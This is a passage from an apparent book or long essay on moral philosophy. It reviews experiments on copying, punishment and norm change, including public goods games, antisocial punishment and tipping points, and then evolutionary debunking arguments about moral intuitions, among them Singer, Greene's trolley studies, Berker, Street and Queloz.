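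## Laboratory studies of copying and punishment

In a laboratory, experimenters set the payoff for each choice, so they know which rule is best and can measure how close people come to it. By contrast, nobody knows what the best marriage rule for England would have been in 1850, so nobody can say how far the actual rule fell short.

### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Researchers in Lille gave university students a wheel with a sliding weight on each of its four spokes. Each student had five tries at placing the weights so that the wheel rolled down a one-metre track as fast as possible, and saw its speed after each try. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each one received the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds, and earned more if his own wheels and the next student's were fast.

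The final wheels built by the first student in each chain averaged about 124 metres an hour, and those built by the fifth averaged about 146. The best possible wheel would have reached about 154. After building, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and guessed which wheel in each pair was faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the fifth students 4.5. The wheels had improved a great deal, although the fifth students apparently knew no more about wheels than the first.

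In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Only 6 of the 56 theories that students inherited covered both relevant principles: how close the weights sit to the axle and where the wheel's balance point lies. Students who inherited one principle mostly built wheels that fitted it, and understood the other principle less well than students who had inherited no theory. Moral codes come with theories too. Someone who has learned that wives obey because women lack judgement is unlikely to try an arrangement that would prove him wrong.

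Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, repeated the work in Gothenburg with 90 people, and again the wheels got faster. But they argued that the Lille test of understanding was flawed, because students practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them. In Gothenburg, scores on the test were unrelated to wheel speed, but the quality of people's written theories was related to it, and the theories improved over the first four generations. The criticism of the test is fair, but it doesn't settle whether people understood their wheels, since someone who inherits a fast wheel can describe it accurately without knowing why it is fast.

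Either way, a student late in a chain who reused the wheel he was given would on average have done better than the first students did after all their tries. This is a small-scale example of the guidance claim. But the wheels would not have improved if every student had only copied. Experimenting carried little risk for the students, because a bad wheel cost them a few euros at most, whereas a Tukanoan mother who experiments with manioc risks her family's health.

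According to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, such improvement requires only selective copying of successful solutions. But *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* adds that people who copy a solution without knowing the reason for it succeed as long as the situation stays the same, but often need the reason to adapt when the situation changes. A village that forbids lending at interest may not reconsider the rule when merchants start to borrow for trade if it has forgotten that the rule was meant to stop lenders from preying on desperate neighbours.

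### Copying what does nothing

People also copy useless steps. In 2005, the psychologists Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box with a stick, including some steps that did nothing. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied everything. When it was transparent, so that they could see which steps were useless, the chimpanzees mostly left those out, but the children still copied them. A habit like this would preserve the two days' wait for manioc, whose benefit no one can see, but it would also preserve pointless rituals.

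*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* describes a 1961 experiment in which Jacobs and Campbell tested how long a group can keep up a mistake. They asked people in a dark room to judge how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but an illusion made it seem to move. At first the group consisted mostly of the experimenters' collaborators, who gave wildly exaggerated answers, and the real participants went along with them. The experimenters then replaced the collaborators one at a time with newcomers, and kept replacing members after the last collaborator had gone. The exaggeration lasted for several more replacements, but it shrank steadily until people gave the ordinary answers.

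The exaggeration may have faded because newcomers relied partly on their own eyes. Suppose that people judging alone would say 4 inches, that the collaborators say 16, and that each newcomer gives four-fifths weight to the group's answers and one-fifth to what he sees. The exaggeration of 12 inches falls to about 4 after five newcomers and to about 1 after ten. Any weight on their own eyes, however small, would eventually eliminate it, but it would last forever if they relied only on the group.

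But the light never moved, so when the group went back to what people see on their own, it was still wrong. The fading of an arbitrary norm therefore doesn't by itself bring a group closer to the truth. If people have a natural bias, for instance against strangers, a norm that corrects it could fade in the same way.

Whether copying leads to improvement seems to depend a good deal on how quickly people find out what works. In one experiment, people built towers after seeing those of earlier builders. When the experimenters measured each tower immediately, the scores rose steadily from one generation to the next. When they waited five minutes and tested each tower's stability before measuring it, builders found it harder to tell whether a new design would score well. They relied more on copying, each chain of builders developed its own recognisable style, and the towers hardly improved.

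In another experiment, groups of four chose together between two kinds of puzzle, one of which paid better. Every 12 minutes a newcomer replaced the longest-serving member, for 10 to 15 generations. The groups developed traditions that tended towards the better-paid choice, and these traditions were stronger when earnings depended more on the choice.

### Moving to groups that punish

Experiments on punishment mostly use the public goods game. Each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund and divides it equally among the members. The group earns the most if everyone gives everything, but each member earns more by giving nothing, whatever the others give.

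In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach had 84 people, in seven groups of 12, choose between two sets of rules in each of 30 rounds. Under both sets, people contributed to a fund and then saw what each of the others who had chosen the same rules had given. Only one set then allowed them to spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the recipient.

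Each member had 20 tokens to contribute to a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6, and received another 20 tokens afterwards. If nobody punished, each member earned 52 tokens when everyone contributed everything and 40 when nobody contributed. In a group of 12, a member who contributed his 20 tokens got only 2.7 of them back, so keeping them left him 17.3 better off. If six others each spent one token on punishing him, he would lose 18, which is more than he gained by not contributing.

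Only 37% chose the arrangement with punishment in the first round, and they earned an average of 39, compared with 44 for the others. But members who contributed little usually gave more after others punished them, and everyone could see the average earnings under both arrangements. By the last round, 93% had joined the one with punishment. Anyone who compared the two after three or four rounds would have rejected the one that turned out better.

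Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment as exactly as they could with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. These are the results for the last round, with the original for comparison:

| Laboratory | Share choosing punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Earnings with punishment | Earnings without |
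|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. Too few people chose punishment in Oxford, and the difference in earnings was too uncertain to meet the criteria in Oxford and Warsaw. The replication kept the original payoffs, so it doesn't show what would happen if punishing cost more. Lo Iacono and colleagues also warned against extending the result to places with different cultural traditions.

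In the earlier example, traders who wanted to deal candidly needed 64% of the town to join them before candour benefited them. The people in this experiment avoided that problem by dealing only with others who had chosen the same rules, as the twenty candid traders might have done.

### Punishing the generous

That warning about culture was well founded. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world, and found that people in some places punished high contributors as much as low ones. Paying to hurt someone who has just made you richer is hard to explain as self-interest. Such punishment was rare in some student populations and common in others. *Understanding and addressing cultural variation in costly antisocial punishment* reports that students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu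 and Zurich quickly learned to profit from cooperation, while many in Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens punished the generous. *Anti-social Punishment*, a summary of the study, lists seven cities where the power to punish left contributions more or less unchanged: Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk, Athens, Samara, Dnipropetrovsk and Riyadh.

This kind of punishment was more common in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the power to punish does good only where norms of cooperation are strong. If so, punishment is a poor explanation of how a society first acquires good norms, since it works only for people who already have them.

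The link is a correlation, however, and *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority* points out that causation may run the other way, with people cooperating little because others punish them for it. When the researchers varied the level of cooperation in a two-player game, more cooperation led to more punishment of cooperators, the reverse of the pattern across countries.

How much people punish and cooperate also depends on the task. Fatas and Mateu (2015), in *Antisocial punishment in two social dilemmas*, worked in southern Europe, where people often punish the generous, and confirmed that this undermined cooperation in the ordinary game. When they changed one rule so that the lowest contribution determined what the whole group got, people punished less, contributed much more and ended up better off.

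Mistakes make the effects of punishment worse. In the online experiments in *The cost of noise*, people punished more when the outcome of punishment was uncertain, but more of the punishment fell on cooperators, and contributions did not rise to make up for it. Gossip is hardly more accurate than the punishment in these experiments.

### Punishing people who refuse to waste money

In all these games, contributing was good for the group. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) tested what people do when it isn't. In Melbourne, 232 students played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each student received 30 units per round and could contribute up to 20. In some groups, each contributed unit returned 0.25 to every member, so the group neither gained nor lost. In others it returned 0.2, so the giver lost 0.8, the other three gained 0.6 in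 total, and the group lost 0.2. In half the groups, students could also spend one unit to take three units away from another student.

| Return to each member per unit | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (no effect on the group's total) | 1.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.20 (the group loses) | 0.7 | 3.4 |

When contributing harmed the group, students who could punish gave 2.7 more units per round than those who could not. Each unit contributed meant a loss of 0.2, so over 20 rounds the extra contributions lost 10.8 units per student, not counting the losses from punishment. Each penalty took one unit from the punisher and three from the victim, a total equal to the group's loss when one student contributed the full 20 units.

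Confusion or spite probably doesn't explain this, since the students had passed a quiz on the rules and mostly said they punished for fairness or to get others to contribute. In a second experiment, 115 people read the instructions for the harmful version and earned extra money for guessing which rating most others would give each contribution. More than half rated giving nothing "very inappropriate". Among the 30 who had also seen the record of a game with punishment, those who saw more punishment rated giving nothing as more inappropriate. So punishment may convince onlookers that a bad rule is right, as well as making people obey it.

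The students probably brought the rule from outside the laboratory, where a person who takes from a common fund and gives nothing usually is harming the others. They applied a rule that normally does good to a case where it did harm, and enforced it without calculating its effects. The experiment shows people enforcing a harmful rule that looked like generosity. This is a much weaker result than Boyd and Richerson's claim that punishment can maintain any behaviour, but many of the worst rules in history have also looked like virtues.

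Rewards can have the same effect. Kamijo, Kira and Nitta (2020), in *Even Bad Social Norms Promote Positive Interactions*, found that people made more of these wasteful contributions when they could reward one another. Neighbours may have sustained coverture as effectively by praising obedient wives as by shunning disobedient ones.

Because the results are so mixed, it makes sense to vary the conditions systematically. Alsobay and Rand (2025) did this in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, with 7,100 participants playing 360 versions of the game that varied 14 features. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on what people earned ranged from a gain of 43% to a loss of 44%. The features also interacted. For example, whether a longer game made punishment more effective depended on whether members could talk to one another.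 Statistical models built from the data predicted the results of new experiments better than either laypeople or specialists did.

This counts against judging a norm by how well people cooperate under it, because an observer who recorded only contributions would have considered punishment a success throughout.

### How many people it takes to change a norm

If a group has settled on a bad rule, a few determined people might still change it. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, members met in random pairs and each typed a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon agreed on a name. The researchers then added collaborators who always used a different name.

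In the five groups where collaborators made up less than 25% of members, on average only 6% of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five where collaborators made up 25% to 31%, at least 72% of the others were. In one pair of groups, a single extra collaborator made the difference between failure and success.

In the researchers' model, a quarter of a group can overturn the habit of the rest because people choose whichever name has worked better with their recent partners. A memory of about 12 partners fitted the participants' behaviour. In a group with 15% collaborators, the chance that seven or more of someone's last 12 partners were collaborators is about 1 in 1,500. With 25%, it is about 1 in 70. Each person who switches makes the new name more common, and above the threshold people switch to it faster than they switch back.

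Centola and colleagues stressed that the threshold of a quarter is not universal. People care more about their moral rules than about the name of a face, and nobody in this experiment punished a member for using the wrong name. In the researchers' model, however, a bias towards the established name raised the threshold only slightly.

More important for the improvement claim, neither name was better than the other. The mechanism favors the most stubborn people, so a determined quarter of a group could replace a good rule with a bad one. The researchers mentioned the Chinese government's use of paid commenters to steer online discussion.

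### Visible results and the freedom to leave

Participants in the experiment by Gürerk and his colleagues could see how well each arrangement paid and could switch to the other at no cost. The Melbourne groups stayed together for 20 rounds, had no rival arrangement to join, and never saw what groups without punishment earned. Their members might well have left if they could.

Agreement also seems to help. In *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* (2018), people could move between groups with different systems of punishment and could agree on how members ought to behave. They soon arrived at arrangements that made them better off and needed very little punishment. Punishment is wasteful mainly because punishing is costly, so these arrangements are a considerable improvement on letting people punish whoever annoys them.

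Merchants choosing a town to trade in, or a credit club to join, are in roughly this position. But an English wife in 1850 could neither observe an equal marriage nor easily leave her own. Laboratory results that favour copying and punishment therefore give weak support to the rules of marriage and somewhat better support to the rules of trade.

### How far hours can stand for generations

A generation in the wheel experiments lasted about half an hour, and Högberg and colleagues list many other differences from the way real techniques develop. The participants were nearly all Western university students, they worked on a computer screen rather than with their hands, and their lives did not depend on the result. In Gothenburg, the fifth person in each chain wrote a worse theory, knowing that nobody would read it.

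Some of these differences make improvement look easier than it is. A student saw the speed of his wheel within a minute, but many moral rules take decades to show their effects. The experimenters also measured success in a single number, so it was clear which wheel or arrangement was better. People who disagree about what makes a life go well can't compare moral codes that easily.

Other differences between the experiments and real societies make bad norms look more fragile in the laboratory. *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* notes that its experimental norms lacked the motives that sustain norms in real groups. Its participants only wanted to do well in front of strangers and to settle their own uncertainty about how far a light moved. The exaggerated estimates disappeared within an afternoon, whereas foot-binding, which mothers passed on to their daughters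 and which affected the daughters' marriage prospects, lasted about a thousand years.

The games also leave out effects on people who aren't playing, so a cartel that punished its members for charging fair prices would count as a success.

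## Arguments from the evolutionary origin of moral intuitions

The people in the Melbourne experiment who disapproved of giving nothing to a wasteful fund probably brought that feeling with them to the laboratory. Knowing where such feelings come from might help us know when to trust them. Several philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain their origin through human evolution, and some have concluded that our strongest moral feelings deserve less trust than we give them.

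### How a debunking argument works

A walker believes that north lies across the valley because his compass points that way. Then he finds a magnet in the lid of the case, which would have made the needle point that way wherever north was. He hasn't learned that north lies somewhere else, but he has lost his reason for thinking it lies across the valley. If he later sees the Pole Star above the far side, he has a reason again.

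Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane set out its form in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The premises are that some process caused a belief and that this process does not track the truth, meaning it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified until the person finds other support for it. Mill argued this way when he suggested that his judge had been tampered with, as did Sidgwick when he listed the causes that had distorted common morality.

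Few causes of moral feelings make them completely uninformative. If people feel that 90% of harmful acts and 90% of harmless ones are wrong, the feeling is no evidence of harm. But if the figures are 90% and 30%, and half of all the acts are harmful, an act that feels wrong has a 75% chance of being harmful. So it is usually more helpful to ask how sensitive a feeling is to harm than whether it is sensitive at all.

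People who think we ought to keep our promises may believe that a promise binds us whatever the consequences, and may also believe that people live better when they keep their word. Suppose natural selection gave us the feeling of being bound because those who lacked it lost partners and left fewer children. The feeling would then have arisen even if promises had no authority of their own, so it doesn't show that they have any. But traders would still stop lending to people who broke their word, and towns without trust would still be poorer. Our evidence that the rule does good comes from what happens when people keep or break promises, so it doesn't depend on the feeling's origin.

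The four claims about a rule concern only its effects. A debunking argument threatens them when the feeling is people's only evidence about those effects. A Victorian husband might never have asked any wives whether obedience made them happy, and believed that it did because the arrangement suited him. His belief about the rule's effects would have been as badly supported as his belief in its authority.

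### Singer on kinship and fairness

Hume observed that a man naturally loves his children more than his nephews, his nephews more than his cousins and his cousins more than strangers, and that people's idea of duty follows the same order. In *Ethics and Intuitions*, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer (2005) argued that Hume had described our feelings correctly but could not explain them, because he lived before Darwin. People share more genes with their children than with their cousins, so genes that make people favour close relatives tend to spread. A love of mankind in general would not evolve this way, because selection between whole species is too slow and rare.

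According to a formula the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a gene for helping a relative can spread if r × b > c. Here c is the helper's loss and b the relative's gain, both counted in offspring, and r is the chance that the two share the gene by descent. For a child r is 1/2, for a nephew 1/4 and for a first cousin 1/8. Selection can favour giving up 1 unit if a child gains more than 2, a nephew more than 4, or a cousin more than 8. A utilitarian would give up 1 unit for anyone who gained more than 1.

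Singer traced fairness to the exchange of favours. A monkey picks parasites off another and later presents its own back to be groomed, and monkeys may attack one that fails to return the service. An animal that groomed everyone would spend its time on others and keep its own lice, so monkeys have to distinguish those who repay from those who cheat. Singer thought that once such animals could talk, they might call repayment right and cheating wrong, and that ideas of desert and punishment would follow.

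Singer did not think this evolutionary history justified putting one's family first. Darwin had joked about a newspaper that credited him with proving that "might is right", and Singer considered every attempt to read a moral direction into evolution the same kind of mistake. He used the history only to weaken a common argument against utilitarianism. In one version, a sheriff can stop a mob from lynching half a dozen innocent people by framing one innocent man. Utilitarianism seems to require framing him, nearly everyone feels that this would be wrong, and critics conclude that the theory is false. Singer replied that a moral theory doesn't have to agree with such feelings if they are left over from our evolutionary past.

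That reply also counts against John Rawls's method of adjusting a theory and our considered judgements until they fit each other. Rawls compared this with fitting a scientific theory to observations. Singer thinks the comparison fails because a moral theory is meant to tell us what to do, not to explain why we think as we do.

Even if Singer is right about the feeling, the rule against framing innocent people may do a great deal of good. If sheriffs gave in whenever a mob was angry enough, people would learn to form mobs, and nobody would be safe from being framed. The same may be true of the rule against incest. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told his subjects a story in which an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Most people call this wrong, give reasons that the story has already ruled out, and then say that they just know.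 Their feeling evidently doesn't depend on harm in the particular case. But siblings who refrained only when they foresaw harm would sometimes misjudge the risk, so a feeling that arises whatever they predict may protect them better.

### The trolley studies

Singer relied heavily on experiments by Joshua Greene, a philosopher and psychologist then at Princeton. They used cases in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one case, someone can hit a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person instead. Most people approve of hitting the switch. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. Most people disapprove of pushing the stranger, although either act would kill one person to save five.

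Philosophers have looked for a principle that would justify this difference. One suggestion is that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But suppose the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley would kill them if it were not stopped by the body of the man on the loop. Turning the trolley then uses him as a means too, and most people still approve.

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (2001), Greene and four colleagues asked why people respond as they do. In each of two experiments, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas in a brain scanner and judged each proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train. The researchers called a moral dilemma personal if the action could be expected to cause serious bodily harm to a particular person or group, and did more than deflect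 an existing threat onto someone else. Examples included pushing the stranger and taking one patient's organs to save five others. They called the other moral dilemmas impersonal, including whether to turn the trolley and whether to keep the money from a lost wallet.

Brain areas associated with emotion were more active when students considered the personal dilemmas, and some areas associated with working memory were less active. Greene and his colleagues also predicted that people who approved of a personal harm would be slow to say so, because they would have to overcome a feeling against it. In the second experiment, participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of a personal harm and 5.0 seconds to reject one. In the other dilemmas, approving and rejecting did not take significantly different amounts of time.

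The researchers called this conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive", but Singer went further. He thought the slower students had overcome an emotion and reasoned to the rational answer, since five deaths are a greater tragedy than one. He traced the emotion to a time when people could attack each other only at close range, by hitting, strangling or clubbing. He argued that switches that kill at a distance are too recent to have shaped our inherited feelings, and that how long a way of killing has existed has no moral importance.

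The evidence from response times soon proved unsound. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, pointed out that the personal dilemmas included some that hardly anyone would hesitate over, such as whether to push an unpleasant boss off a building. Suppose ten people answer that question and the footbridge question. On the footbridge question, four approve and six refuse, and everyone takes 7 seconds. All ten refuse to kill the boss, in 3 seconds each. Approvals then average 7 seconds and refusals 4.5, although approving and refusing took equally long on the footbridge question. Greene's team later acknowledged that the gap between approvals and refusals disappeared when they removed such cases, and other researchers who reanalysed the data found that the results contradicted the prediction.

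The classification of the dilemmas was also poor. Berker reports that Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers which dilemmas involved a choice between a utilitarian option and a rule. A majority saw such a choice in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones.

Other findings give Greene better support. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues, in *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment*, scanned more people and concluded that reasoning and emotion sometimes compete. Berker describes a study in which people with damage to a brain region involved in emotion approved of personal harms more often than others did, and another in which people approved of the push more often after watching a comedy sketch. But when Greene's team gave people a second mental task to do while they made their judgements, utilitarian answers became slower but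 not less common. If those answers depended on effortful reasoning, they should have become less common too. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, said there was strong evidence that intuitive emotion drives moral judgement, but denied that emotion alone explains it.

Later work has weakened the idea that reasoning produces the utilitarian answer. In 2015 Kahane and colleagues reported that people who approved of sacrificing one person for five showed no special concern for humanity as a whole, and were if anything more inclined to egoism. In 2019 Bence Bago and Wim De Neys made people answer immediately, then let them think and answer again. Most of those who accepted the sacrifice after thinking had already accepted it in their first answer. The effect of physical force has held up much better. In 2022 an international team led by Bago studied more than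 27,000 people in 45 countries and found that those in Western, Eastern and Southern countries all judged a killing more harshly when the killer used his own strength.

People may be reluctant to approve of the push partly because of its likely results. Berker notes that in a 2009 study by Greene's team, people who were unwilling to assume that the push was certain to save the five were more likely to condemn it. Counting only lives, a successful push saves four on balance and a failed one loses one, so pushing does good on average if it works more than one time in five. People in real life who are convinced that they must throw a stranger to his death to save five others are very likely right less often than that. A feeling that stops them would then save lives on balance, even if it also stopped the few who were right. Singer himself, citing Sidgwick, allowed that we might not want to praise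 people who can push strangers off bridges, in case they do it when it saves nobody.

### Groups, strangers and unfamiliar problems

In a talk called *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), Greene compared the moral mind to a camera. Its automatic settings are our gut reactions, which are quick but inflexible, and its manual mode is conscious reasoning, which is slow but flexible. A photographer needs both. His book *Moral Tribes*, published the same year, adds an account of what the automatic settings are for. Greene imagined several tribes of herders living around a forest, each with its own rules about land and animals that keep its members from ruining one another. When fire clears the forest and the tribes all move onto the new pasture, they fight because each is sure its own rules are right. Greene called this the tragedy of commonsense morality. He thought that feelings such as guilt,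 gratitude and anger at cheats evolved to help people cooperate within a group, and that they often make disputes between groups worse. For those disputes, he recommended utilitarian reasoning as a common currency.

On the guidance claim, Greene thinks people do more good by following their moral feelings within their group and by calculating when they deal with other groups. Some field evidence fits this. The villagers of Törbel had one good rule that protected their pasture and another that kept outsiders off it. But common morality includes more than the feelings Greene describes. Most people who buy and sell now think they should be honest with strangers, and Hayek argued that such rules spread even though they went against the instincts of the small band.

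Greene's more general principle, which he defended in his 2014 article *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, is that we should rely less on gut reactions when a problem is unfamiliar, meaning that evolution, culture and personal experience have not prepared us for it. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticised this notion of unfamiliarity, and it is hard to apply. Violence at close quarters is one of the oldest human problems, while killing with a railway switch is one of the newest, so Greene's principle implies that we should trust our horror at the push more than our calm about the switch. He could answer that the unfamiliar part is saving five people by killing one. But then nearly any problem is familiar under one description and unfamiliar under another, and people can choose the description that suits them.

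Reasoning about a dispute between groups is also prone to bias, because the people doing it usually belong to one of the groups. A herder who calculates what would be best for everyone on the new pasture has to estimate how much the other tribes would suffer from losing it, and he has a reason to underestimate their suffering.

### Whether the science does any work

Berker's main objection would stand even if Greene's experiments had been faultless. He considered several ways of getting from the brain scans to the conclusion that we should distrust our feelings about the footbridge:

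- Emotion causes these feelings, so they carry no weight. But many philosophers think that emotions help us notice what matters, and somebody would have to show that they don't.
- Emotions work by quick shortcuts, and shortcuts are unreliable. But psychologists can call a shortcut in arithmetic unreliable because they know the right answers, and in morality the right answers are what people disagree about.
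- The feelings evolved for an environment that no longer exists. But evolution also produced our capacity to count lives, along with our capacity for mathematics and science.
- The feelings respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which has no moral importance. Berker thought this the best version.

The last argument needs the premise that closeness doesn't matter morally, which is itself an intuition and can't be established by brain scans. Once we accept it, we have a reason to distrust the feelings whichever part of the brain produces them, so the scans add nothing. Berker was also unsure that closeness is what people respond to. In an example by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people are sitting on a giant turntable in the trolley's path. Someone can push the turntable to swing them clear, but it will crush a bystander. This is a personal harm by Greene's criteria, yet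 Kamm judged it permissible.

Berker was right about the brain scans, but his objection doesn't rule out other psychological evidence. Simple questionnaires can show that people's judgements change with the use of muscular force, which people may not know about themselves. The missing premise is also easier to supply if we only want to know whether common rules promote well-being. We can ask whether killing at close quarters does more harm than killing at a distance, or whether people willing to do it are more dangerous, without deciding whether closeness matters morally in itself. If neither is true, a feeling that depends on closeness is a poorer guide to well-being than one that doesn't.

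### Street's dilemma and impartial benevolence

Sharon Street extended the argument to all values in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Realists hold that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. Parents who thought it good to abandon their babies left few descendants, so hardly anybody thinks so now. Street argued that selection has shaped most of our values in similar ways. If selection was unrelated to the truths realists believe in, our values match them only by luck. She compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the course.

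A realist might reply that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive what is truly good. Street answered that we don't need this hypothesis. An ancestor who falsely believed there was no lion in the grass got eaten, so we have to mention the lion to explain why true beliefs about lions helped. But parents who feed their children have more surviving children whether or not feeding them is good in itself. She concluded that realism is false and that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value.

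On Street's view, people who value well-being can still judge rules by it. But someone who cares only about his own nation need not be mistaken, which is an uncomfortable result for utilitarians.

Singer gave part of an answer in 2005. He wrote that the judgement that five deaths are worse than one doesn't seem to come from our evolutionary past, because we did not evolve to love mankind. He compared it with Sidgwick's principle, which Sidgwick thought self-evident, that the good of one individual matters no more than the good of any other. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer developed the idea in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They proposed trusting an intuition if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers independently agree, and if no evolutionary or other process that doesn't track truth could plausibly explain it.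 They argued that impartial benevolence, unlike loyalty to kin, passes the last test, because selection would have worked against people who spent their resources on strangers. Selection did favour the ability to reason, but reasoning can also lead to truths that never helped anyone survive, as it does in advanced mathematics.

Sidgwick had been unable to show that pursuing one's own good is less rational than pursuing the good of all. They applied the same test to this problem and concluded that pursuing the good of all is more rational, since evolution easily explains why self-interest seems rational.

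Impartial benevolence probably does not pass their test. Berker found it hard to believe that evolution had no part in utilitarian intuitions. A band that lost five hunters was worse off than one that lost one, so selection could have favoured people who minded the larger loss more, at least among their own. People may then have extended the habit to strangers by reasoning, or because religions taught it, or because despised people had an interest in saying that everyone counts equally. These explanations would not refute the principle, but they would undermine the case for exempting it, which depended on there being none.

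Kahane objected in *Evolution and Impartiality* (2014) that even if the principle of counting everyone's good equally survives, it doesn't tell us what anyone's good is. A utilitarian has to add that suffering is bad, and evolution explains that conviction at least as easily as it explains love of one's children, since animals that didn't mind injury were less likely to survive. If the evolutionary explanation discredits partiality, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and a defense of that belief may also work for partiality.

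Utilitarians can reply that suffering is a special case, because someone with toothache knows from the experience itself that it is bad. This is plausible for his own toothache but less plausible as a reason to care about toothache in general, and a parent can likewise say he knows from experience that his child matters. Kahane's objection seems to me stronger than this reply, and it makes debunking a poor argument for utilitarians in particular to use.

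The evolutionary origin of our moral intuitions doesn't change the effects of following moral rules. If keeping promises prevents a certain amount of misery, it does so whether or not evolution explains why we object to misery. Similarly, de Lazari-Radek and Singer could reject the authority of the rule that we should put family first and still accept Sidgwick's reasons for thinking it useful, such as that children need somebody in particular to look after them. But a rich man who feels that he ought to leave everything to his children can't treat that feeling as evidence that the bequest does good, because Hamilton's formula predicts much the same feeling however much the money could have helped others.

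### Origins that support a rule

An account of a rule's origin can also count in its favour. Matthieu Queloz (2021), in *Ideas as Remedies to Inconveniences*, read Hume's story about property this way. Hume called the state of nature, in which people have no rules of property, a fiction. In Queloz's reading it works like a simplified model in physics, in which we can vary people's generosity or the supply of goods and see when they would need a rule about who keeps what.

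Queloz found three kinds of support for justice in the story. The story reveals nothing shameful in the origin of justice, explains a puzzling idea by ordinary human motives, and shows that people who thought about their needs would see that they had reason to promote respect for property. The people in the story need not have seen this, because self-interest was enough to get the rule started.

The rule of property would be useless in a war of all against all, as it would be in Hume's imagined worlds of plenty or boundless generosity. Because the rule depends on scarcity, Queloz predicted that places with plentiful land and scarce cattle would have strict rules about cattle and looser ones about land. Colonisers, who often claimed that the people whose land they took had no concept of property, could easily have overlooked the looser rules. If societies regularly faced conflicts over scarce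 goods and developed no rules at all, that would count against Hume's account, whereas Sidgwick's survey offered no comparable test.

But this argument, like Hume's own, supports having some rule of property, not any particular one. Queloz acknowledged that Hume's account would have been stronger if it had explained why the property norms of his day took the form they did. The argument also gives Hume's "sensible knave" no reason to stop cheating when he can do so safely.

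Queloz's reading makes it harder to separate a rule's authority from its usefulness. In a large society, self-interest is not enough to keep people honest, so the rule works only if most people value honesty for itself. If a debunker persuaded them that honesty has no authority, some might cheat more, and the rule would do less good. Queloz thought that Hume's explanation, at least, would not have this effect, since a person can learn why people came to respect property and still respect it for the reasons he always had. That seems likely if he learns that the rule meets a need he shares, but he will probably react differently if he learns that it was invented to keep him in his place.

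In *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017), Kim Sterelny and Ben Fraser offered a partial defence of moral thought in general. They proposed that moral facts are facts about cooperation and what sustains or undermines it. People who judged correctly which conduct keeps partners together would have chosen better partners and kept them longer, so selection would have favoured true moral beliefs, much as it favoured true beliefs about predators. On this account, any match between evolved moral beliefs and moral facts need not be the coincidence that Street described. Sterelny and Fraser did not claim to vindicate all moral thinking, because they thought it had several origins and that tracking the truth was only one of them.

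Their proposal supports the usefulness claim for rules that hold a group together. But like the approval of cooperation in the sixty societies, it does not show how such rules affect outsiders, since a raiding party also needs loyalty and a fair division of the loot.

### Genes and culture

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*, researchers have moved towards a mixed view, in which culture greatly modifies a common biological core. Singer also allowed for cultural influence, suggesting that many people who no longer believe in Christianity keep the feelings about suicide and euthanasia that it taught their parents.

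Whether a belief came from genes or from teaching matters less than one might expect. The origin of a belief about what does good supports it only if harmful effects would have tended to weaken the belief, and this varies among both genetic and cultural processes.

| Belief | Likely cause | If it did harm, would that have weakened it? |
|---|---|---|
| People should pay their debts | Traders stop dealing with those who don't | Usually, because the traders bear the losses |
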